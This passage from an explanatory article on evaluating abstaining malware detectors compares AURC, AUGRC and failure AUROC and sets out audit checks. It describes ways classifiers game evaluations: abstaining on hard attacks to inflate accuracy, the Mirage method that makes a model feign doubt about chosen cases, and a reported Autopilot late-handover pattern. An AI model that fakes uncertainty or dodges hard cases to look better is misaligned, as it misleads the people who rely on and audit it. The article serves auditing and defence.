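By their assessment, only AUGRC meets all five. Failure AUROC fails the first because it ignores how many errors there are. AURC fails the second and third, as the ten verdicts above show. Errors at ranks 1 and 10 and errors at ranks 5 and 6 are both eight swaps of neighbouring verdicts away from the ideal order, yet AURC is twice as high for errors at ranks 1 and 10. The detector with errors at ranks 4, 5 and 6 has lower accuracy and a lower failure AUROC than the one with errors at ranks 1 and 10, but a better AURC. Traub and colleagues make the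 same point with three invented rankings of 20 verdicts.

AUGRC avoids this because it depends only on accuracy, a, and failure AUROC, A:

AUGRC = (1 − A) × a(1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2.

The formula matches Kuboyama's straight-line version. Raising either quantity while the other stays fixed always lowers AUGRC. AUGRC is the chance that, of two cases drawn at random, the first has a wrong verdict and ranks above the second.

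Traub and colleagues then compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets. On five of the six, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three. The rankings under each measure were largely stable across 500 random resamples of each test set, so chance is unlikely to explain the changes.

In one comparison on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, AURC was better for the method with lower accuracy and a worse ranking. The other method made 446 errors, and four very confident ones were enough to give it the worse AURC. The photographs with the most confident errors were ambiguous or mislabeled, which suggests that AURC magnifies labeling mistakes.

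AURC penalizes errors most heavily when the classifier is most confident, which is a concern when testing malware detectors because the labels usually come from antivirus votes. Suppose a detector is very confident that an app is clean, but the app is labeled malware because two of 70 antivirus products flag it. The detector may be right, but AURC would heavily penalize its verdict.

### Why a security test might still use it

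Herzog and colleagues chose excess AURC as the main ranking measure in AURORA, their method for evaluating malware detectors, because it gives extra weight to confident errors, the property that Traub and colleagues object to. A confident error stays in the kept set as the threshold rises and removes more doubtful verdicts, so no analyst sees it. Failure AUROC can hide such errors, as it does for the two orders in the ten-verdict example that both score 0.50. AUGRC counts them but gives less weight than AURC to the top of the ranking, where they do the most damage.

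Excess AURC and AUGRC ranked AURORA's sixteen combinations of detector and confidence score in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would be an identical order. The gaps between methods differed more. *DRMD*'s agent, whose most confident verdicts were unusually unreliable, trailed DeepDrebin by 0.0087 on excess AURC but by only 0.0026 on AUGRC.

The case for excess AURC is strongest when a detector acts without review only on its surest verdicts. It is weaker in AURORA's own simulation, where a typical detector keeps almost nine in ten apps, so errors at the top and in the middle of the ranking both go through without review. Traub and colleagues suggest averaging over only part of the curve when some coverages are irrelevant. For a malware detector, that part might be 80% to 100% coverage, as long as the tester fixes the range before seeing the results. Otherwise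 the developer could again choose the range that makes the detector look best.

Excess AURC is also hard to compare across detectors with different error rates. Even the ideal order has an AURC above zero, because at full coverage the detector has to include its errors. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which applies selective prediction to identifying molecules, notes that a model with many errors has a high AURC even with a perfect ranking, and reports a relative version instead. Subtracting the ideal value removes only part of this dependence on the error rate. A detector that ranks its verdicts at random has an excess AURC of about 0.078 if 8.1% of them are wrong, AURORA's typical error rate, and about 0.179 if 20% are wrong. AURORA's sixteen combinations ranged from 0.045 to 0.082, so the worst ranked its verdicts about as well as a random order would.

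Herzog and colleagues therefore read excess AURC alongside F1 rather than as a pure measure of ranking. They also calculate it separately for each month. When they pooled all 30 months, only 3.7% of the compared pairs came from the same month, so the result mostly reflected how scores shifted over time. Pooling also reversed the order of DeepDrebin and its Transcendent version.

### The gap to a perfect ranking

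A large excess AURC doesn't show what is wrong with a detector. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures the gap between ideal and actual accuracy at each coverage. If a classifier is right about a fraction *a* of all cases, the ideal order gives 100% accuracy until coverage reaches *a*, and *a* divided by the coverage after that. In the 10,000-file example, the ideal accuracy at 92% coverage is 100% and the actual accuracy is 98.92%, a gap of 1.08 points. Adding up the gap over all coverages gives the excess AURC.

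Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap to five sources:

- cases that the available features cannot settle
- a model too simple to learn what the features do show
- a confidence score that puts cases in the wrong order
- chance, in a test of limited size
- imperfect training, and data that has changed since training

The harmless and malicious torch apps are an example of the first source. Because their features are identical, no confidence score can rank a wrong verdict on one below a right verdict on the other. Even the best possible detector may therefore have a gap from the ideal order, because that order assumes knowledge of which verdicts are wrong, which no detector has.

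Calibration, a popular fix, does very little to improve the ranking. It adjusts confidence scores so that, for example, verdicts with a score of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. If it turns every 0.9 into 0.8 and every 0.7 into 0.6, the scores may be more accurate, but their order stays the same, and so does the set of cases the detector keeps at any given coverage. In tests on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, Rabanser and Papernot found that a standard calibration method made the probabilities much more accurate but left the gap almost unchanged. With only two classes, as in malware detection, that method can't change the order at all. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because it reorders the verdicts.

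The gap widened on corrupted photographs and on medical images from a different hospital, and it widened further as the corruption grew. Malware drift poses the same kind of problem, though the experiments did not include security data. Calibration still matters for Chow's rule, which compares a probability with a cost, but a team that sets its threshold by a review quota needs only the confidence ranking.

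### What an average over thresholds leaves out

AUGRC discourages avoidance only because it averages generalized risk across thresholds. A vendor who published generalized risk at a single threshold would still score better by abstaining on the hard files, as the first table shows.

AUGRC also needs a verdict on every file. A detector with a built-in option to abstain may have no other verdict to report, and a scanner that crashes on a file gives none. If the tester drops those files, the score again rewards avoiding hard cases. In the example, dropping the 800 hard files improves AUGRC from 0.0031 to 0.0012. Counting them as wrong verdicts with the lowest confidence would instead worsen it to 0.0050, which gives developers a reason to make the detector decide.

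In their usual form, all four measures give a missed threat and a false alarm the same weight. Rabanser and Papernot list this as a limit of their analysis, which would need reworking if the errors were weighted differently. AUGRC can use weighted errors directly. Suppose a classifier makes two errors in ten verdicts, one missed threat and one false alarm, and one of them is its most confident verdict and the other its least confident. Unweighted AUGRC is 0.110 in either order. If a missed threat counts as ten false alarms, AUGRC is 1.01 when the missed threat is the most confident verdict and 0.20 when the false alarm is.

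*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) tests abstention on medical grading and builds its curve from errors on the serious cases. It warns that a system can look accurate by abstaining on every case from the smaller classes. But one of its measures divides errors on serious cases by the number of serious cases kept, so at a single threshold that measure has the same weakness as kept-set recall.

*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang et al., 2026) goes further and gives each of 15,000 questions for language models its own penalty for error. Language models set the penalties by comparing four questions at a time and picking those where a failure would matter most and least. The benchmark then averages the value of a model's answers as abstentions replace more and more of those it ranks lowest. This would suit malware detection, where missing a password stealer is much worse than missing an advertising app.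 But the main comparison of 20 models used a confidence score with only two values, "answer" and "refuse", so it barely tests how well the models rank their own answers.

Comparing two detectors' confidence rankings can require labels even for cases where their predictions agree. In an example adapted from Kuboyama, two malware detectors both call two apps clean, but one is more confident about the first app and the other about the second. If only the first app is malicious, the detector that was more confident about the second has the better ranking. Both detectors have the same accuracy, and a tester who labels only the cases where their predictions differ would label neither app.

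In 108 comparisons on nine datasets, labelling the disputed cases was enough to choose the more accurate detector every time, but it never settled which had the better AUGRC. For AUGRC, labelling 20% of the cases could not have settled the choice in 96 of the comparisons. Even with perfect hindsight about which cases to label, the average comparison needed labels for more than half the cases. Where analysts supply the labels, that is a lot of work to choose between two detectors.

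### Two checks at a fixed workload

A company doesn't run its detector at every threshold, so AURORA adds two measures that reflect a limited number of reviews.

Error capture is the share of a month's errors that fall among its B least certain verdicts, where B is the number of cases that analysts can label. With a budget of two reviews, the ten-verdict detector captures both errors if they are at ranks 9 and 10, one if they are at ranks 1 and 10, and neither if they are at ranks 5 and 6. Choosing B of the month's n verdicts at random would capture B/n of the errors on average. Because B is fixed, a detector can't raise its error capture by abstaining more.

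Better verdicts can lower error capture, though. With a budget of 800 reviews, the old model in the 10,000-file example captures 330 of its 429 errors, or 77%. The better model captures 240 of its 339, or 71%. Both leave 99 errors outside the batch, so error capture means little without the number of errors that remain.

The other measure is kept-set F1 at a threshold fixed before the month begins. Error capture is calculated after the month ends, but a detector has to decide about each app when it arrives. Setting the threshold from earlier months' scores tests whether that threshold still works on new software and stops a developer from choosing the one that makes the test month look best.

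A measure based on kept-set F1 doesn't stop a developer from choosing a flattering confidence score, such as one that casts doubt only on "clean" verdicts and so can't lower kept-set F1. Error capture counts false alarms and missed threats equally and doesn't favour such a score. Partly for this reason, the two measures ranked AURORA's sixteen combinations differently, with a correlation weaker than 0.4.

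Herzog and colleagues caution that F1 on the kept apps does not estimate what a detector and its analysts catch together. They also considered the share of all arriving malware that the detector keeps and misses, but left it out of their main results as redundant. A detector could lower that share too by abstaining on hard malware. Threat coverage would reveal this, but none of AURORA's main measures gives it.

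## How can an outsider check whether a detector avoids hard attacks?

A buyer can't work out threat coverage from an accuracy figure alone. Suppose a vendor advertises 98.92%, the kept-set accuracy from the 10,000-file example. The buyer can first examine the vendor's existing test results, then run a new test or pay an auditor to run one.

### Ask for every count

The buyer should ask how many files were in the test and what happened to each one. A full answer accounts for all 10,000: 9,101 right verdicts, 99 wrong ones and 800 abstentions. Without the total, the buyer couldn't tell whether some files had been left out of the other counts.

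VirusTotal's documentation page *analyses object* shows how detailed such a count can be. For each file, VirusTotal counts the antivirus engines that called it malicious, suspicious or harmless. It separately counts those that detected nothing, timed out, failed or don't support that type of file. OPSWAT's *Scan result codes and explanations* adds codes for password-protected documents, archives that contain too much data or too many files, and archives that take too long to unpack.

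Some scanners record a skipped file as clean. According to openSUSE's *clamav document maxsize.patch*, a note for the manual of the open-source scanner ClamAV, the program stops scanning at a size limit and marks the file "OK". It reports such files only if the user switches on an alert. In a table of raw counts, these files would appear among the clean verdicts. An auditor can check for this by submitting harmless files that exceed the documented limits and reading the log.

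Complete counts show how many files have no verdict, but not how many of those files are threats.

### Calculate coverage separately for threats and benign files

In the example, the detector decides 92% of files overall, 94.4% of benign files and 70% of malicious files. A vendor can calculate all three figures from any labelled test. A company that runs the detector on its own files has no labels, but it can estimate threat coverage from samples.

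Suppose an auditor picks 100 of the 800 set-aside files at random, and analysts label them. Since 300 of the 800 are malicious, the sample should contain about 37 malicious files. If it contains exactly 37, a standard formula (the Wilson interval) gives a 95% range for the malicious share of all 800:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.37, n = 100 and z = 1.96, the range is 28% to 47%, or roughly 225 to 375 files. Because 10% of the set is malicious, 100 files drawn from all 10,000 would include about 10 malicious ones.

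To estimate threat coverage, the auditor also needs to know how many threats are in the kept set:

- A random 100 of the 771 alarms should contain about 89 genuine ones, which suggests 686 detected threats.
- A random 1,000 of the 8,429 "clean" verdicts should contain about 2 malicious files, which suggests 17 missed threats.
- The 37 malicious files among the 100 set-aside ones suggest 296 threats without a verdict.

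Threat coverage is then about 703/999, or 70%, with a 95% range of roughly 65% to 76%. Most of the items to label are "clean" verdicts, because threats are so rare among them that a sample of 100 would usually contain none.

The auditor has to choose the files, since a vendor could choose easy ones. The labels are less reliable, because analysts may also struggle with the files that the detector found hard. If they recognise only 90% of the malware, they will find about 34 malicious files in the set-aside sample. Reporting unsettled files separately helps. If analysts call 30 of the 100 files malicious and can't settle another 20, the malicious share is between 30% and 50%.

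In the example, a set-aside file is nearly four times as likely to be malicious as a file from the whole set. The risk is therefore concentrated in the files without verdicts, and the buyer should find out who handles them. But the high share of threats doesn't prove that the developers set the threshold to avoid hard cases and raise the advertised score. A good detector with a threshold set to suit the analysts would also send them new and disguised malware, so its set-aside files would contain a high share of threats too.

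A low share of malware among the set-aside files doesn't rule out that the detector avoids hard attacks either. If it also set aside 2,200 easy benign files, 300 of its 3,000 set-aside files would be malicious, the same 10% as in the whole set, but threat coverage would still be 70%.

### Obtain the withheld verdicts

The auditor should also ask how the detector would have classified the files it set aside. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) defines a classifier's counterfactual score as the score it would have had if it couldn't abstain. In the example, that score is 95.71%. An auditor who can't see the withheld verdicts knows only that between 0 and 800 of them are right, so the score could be anywhere from 91.01% to 99.01%.

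If a classifier always abstains on certain inputs, no statistical method can in general estimate how well it would do on them, because it could be arbitrarily bad. Choe and colleagues therefore propose that regulators require vendors to show evaluators an agreed share of the withheld verdicts, which vendors could do without handing over the model.

If the vendor reveals a random tenth of the withheld verdicts, the auditor sees 80 verdicts, of which about 47 should be right. That narrows the counterfactual score to between 94.8% and 96.5%. About 30 of the 80 files should be malicious, and the detector would have caught about 12 of them, so the auditor also learns that the detector is weak on this malware.

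Choe and colleagues also developed a method for classifiers whose chance of abstaining differs from case to case. The method estimates that chance, estimates the classifier's score using the cases the classifier decided, and combines the two estimates. In simulations with 2,000 cases each, its 95% ranges missed the true difference between two classifiers about 5% of the time, which is the expected rate. The tests used simulated data and photographs, not malware.

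If most of the verdicts a detector withholds are right, it is wasting analysts' time, or somebody has made its confidence look low. If most are wrong, abstaining was sensible, but the detector is poor at classifying these files and the buyer depends on whoever reviews them.

Classification quality can rank two detectors in the wrong order, as it did with the engineer's better model. In an example from Choe and colleagues, two classifiers abstain equally often, but one would be right more often on the hard cases. That classifier has the higher counterfactual score (90% against 80%) but the lower classification quality (66% against 72%).

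Asking for withheld verdicts doesn't help with files that crashed the scanner, because the scanner never reached a verdict on them. The test files must also be new to the vendor, since a detector may do unusually well on files it trained on.

### Fix the threshold, then repeat the test

Kept-set accuracy depends on the threshold, so a vendor who sets the threshold after seeing the results can pick the one that gives the best score. Before the auditor selects any files, the vendor should therefore state in writing the model version, the threshold and how the product treats files it can't scan.

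This prevents the vendor from adjusting the threshold to the new test, but the vendor could still have tuned it earlier to make the detector look better on old files. For example, Transcendent's search for the highest F1 on the files it keeps finishes before the test begins.

The share of files set aside can also change after the threshold is fixed. In the Android tests by Herzog and colleagues, the quota of 400 abstentions a month averaged 11.7% of arriving apps. Thirteen of the sixteen combinations of detector and confidence score set aside less than that, and for twelve of them the shortfall tended to grow. By contrast, CADE set aside 23.6% when it used its own probability. A company can track this rate without any labels, so it is an easy check on a detector already in use. But a steady rate doesn't show that the detector is still setting aside the right files.

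The auditor has to repeat the labelled test on files from later months and measure more than F1, because F1 can rise while the detector's confidence scores become less reliable. On the AndroZoo apps, with 50 new labels a month, DeepDrebin's F1 rose by 1.8 points a month. Over the same test, its failure AUROC, which measures how well its confidence scores separate wrong verdicts from right ones, fell from 76% to 46%, slightly worse than a coin toss.

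The auditor should therefore track threat coverage and a measure of the confidence ranking every month. The newest results will be the least certain, because antivirus products may take weeks to recognise new malware.

### Add known hard attacks

An ordinary test may contain too few hard attacks to show how the detector handles them. The auditor can add some that are already labeled, such as files from EMBER2024's challenge set, which every antivirus product on VirusTotal missed at first.

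If the auditor adds 50 such attacks and the detector sets them all aside, the auditor can be 95% confident that it would set aside at least 94% of similar attacks. Adding 50 harmless files that look just as unusual would show whether the detector sets aside malware in particular or anything unfamiliar. The detector in the example would set aside both groups.

Recent files that the auditor collected privately make a better test than a public challenge set, which the vendor may have trained on. These files still include only attacks that somebody has already caught. The auditor should report results on them separately from results on the ordinary test.

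### Ask what happens to the set-aside files

The share of malware that the whole system stops depends on how it handles files the detector gives no verdict on. A buyer should therefore ask what the system does with those files by default, how many of them analysts actually open, and how long the files wait for review.

An outsider can't reliably tell from a setting's name whether a detector avoids hard attacks. NetApp's *Can the file support bypassing virus scan if the maximum file size* describes storage software that doesn't scan files above a size limit, 2 GB by default. The software lets users open these files even if an administrator has made scanning mandatory.

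An auditor can test the actual procedure by recording how long each added attack waits in the queue and what the analyst decides. The result applies only to the days tested, and analysts who know about the test may work faster than usual.

Timing matters because a system can hand over a case too late for anyone to help. Choe and colleagues cite a US investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot. They say the investigation found 16 incidents in which Autopilot returned control to the driver in the last seconds before a crash, which made its safety record look better. This resembles a detector avoiding hard attacks, but a late handover doesn't by itself show intent, because the system may only just have detected the danger.

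### Can a vendor fake uncertainty?

The checks so far depend on low confidence scores reflecting real doubt. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) shows that a dishonest institution can train a model to appear unsure about cases it can classify correctly. In the paper's example, a lender wants to turn away a certain group, but an open refusal might attract a regulator. The lender's model therefore marks those applicants as "uncertain", and the lender sends them through a review so tiresome that they give up.

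A method called Mirage trains the model normally on most cases. On a chosen group, it pushes the model's probabilities towards an even split, with a small preference for the right answer. A model with two classes might give 0.55 to the right class and 0.45 to the wrong one. The answer is still right, so an accuracy audit finds no problem, but the model's confidence is now below the threshold and the system abstains.

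The feigned doubt does spoil the model's calibration. If 93% of its verdicts with a confidence of 0.55 are right, the model is much better at these cases than its confidence suggests. Auditors can measure this by sorting verdicts into bands of similar confidence and calculating

calibration error = sum over bands of (share of verdicts in the band) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

The auditor needs the model's real confidence scores for this, and a dishonest vendor could supply false ones. Confidential Guardian prevents that with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it:

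1. The vendor commits to a model, which locks its contents without showing them to the auditor.
2. The auditor supplies a reference set of labelled cases.
3. The vendor proves that each verdict and its confidence came from the committed model.
4. The vendor proves that accuracy and average confidence differ by less than an agreed tolerance in every band.

The auditor learns only whether the model passed. Step 3 wouldn't be enough without step 4. The false doubt is part of the model, so a dishonest vendor could truthfully prove that the model produced it.

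Rabanser and colleagues tried the attack and the audit on five datasets. These are the results, with calibration errors and gaps in percentage points:

| Data | Share of cases targeted | Accuracy, before and after | Calibration error, before and after | Gap in the targeted band | Proof time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial points | 5.3% | 97.6% → 97.6% | 3.3 → 9.1 | 37 | 0.03 seconds |
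| CIFAR-100 photographs | 1.0% | 84.0% → 83.9% | 6.6 → 18.2 | 58 | under 333 seconds |
| Faces, sorted by age | 22.9% | 56.9% → 57.0% | 6.7 → 17.3 | 33 | 333 seconds |
| Loan repayment | 2.2% | 91.7% → 91.8% | 0.9 → 2.9 | 11 | 0.42 seconds |
| Income | 8.4% | 85.0% → 84.9% | 1.1 → 2.3 | 9 | 0.73 seconds |

Accuracy barely changed, while the calibration error at least doubled every time. That error is an average, so changing the confidence of 1% of the cases can move it by at most 2 points. It rose by nearly 12 points on CIFAR-100, so most of that rise must have come from other cases. A more precise attack might raise the error less.

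Choosing a tolerance is also difficult. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an auditor might accept an average calibration error of 1 to 3 points, with more leeway for complex data. At 3 points, the manipulated loan and income models would pass, and the honest models for the other three datasets would fail. Checking each band separately works better, because the manipulated loan and income models had gaps of 11 and 9 points in the targeted bands.

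The proofs are practical for small models. At the rates in the table, checking the 9,000 loan cases would take about an hour on a laptop. Checking the 4,741 face photographs would take about 18 days, according to an estimate that Rabanser and colleagues based partly on another proof system.

The audit depends on several assumptions. The reference set must include the cases where the model's confidence is artificially lowered, and this manipulation became much harder to detect as Rabanser and colleagues removed those cases. The model must also have been well calibrated originally, so failing the audit is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove dishonesty. Finally, customers must receive their verdicts from the model that the vendor committed to.

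None of the datasets came from security. A malware detector would be harder to check, because drift can make even an honest detector poorly calibrated, and an auditor may have no examples of the new attacks on which the detector abstains.

Even a perfect calibration audit would miss the main problem described in the earlier sections, because a detector can be bad at hard attacks, abstain on them, and still pass. Suppose the detector in the example gives all 800 hard files a confidence of 0.55. If it would classify 470 of them correctly, or 59%, its confidence is close to its accuracy and the audit would find little wrong. The audit would detect understated confidence if the detector could classify 740 correctly, or 92.5%.

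### A one-page report

A vendor can put most of the answers in one table. Above it, the vendor should state the model version, the threshold and the date it was fixed, the age of the test files and the source of their labels. Each month needs its own table, and so do any attacks that the auditor added. This one is for the 10,000-file example, with the detector abstaining on the 800 hard files:

| | All files | Malicious | Benign |
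|---|---|---|---|
| Files submitted | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Right verdicts | 9,101 | 686 | 8,415 |
| Wrong verdicts | 99 | 14 | 85 |
| Abstentions | 800 | 300 | 500 |
| Skipped, failed or timed out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coverage | 92% | 70% | 94.4% |
| Accuracy on decided files | 98.92% | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| Withheld verdicts that would have been right | 470 | 120 | 350 |
| Accuracy if the detector decides every file | 95.71% | 80.6% | 97.4% |
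| Handled correctly if the system releases set-aside files | 96.01% | 68.6% | 99.1% |
| Handled correctly if the system blocks them | 94.01% | 98.6% | 93.5% |
| Handled correctly if analysts review them all without error | 99.01% | 98.6% | 99.1% |
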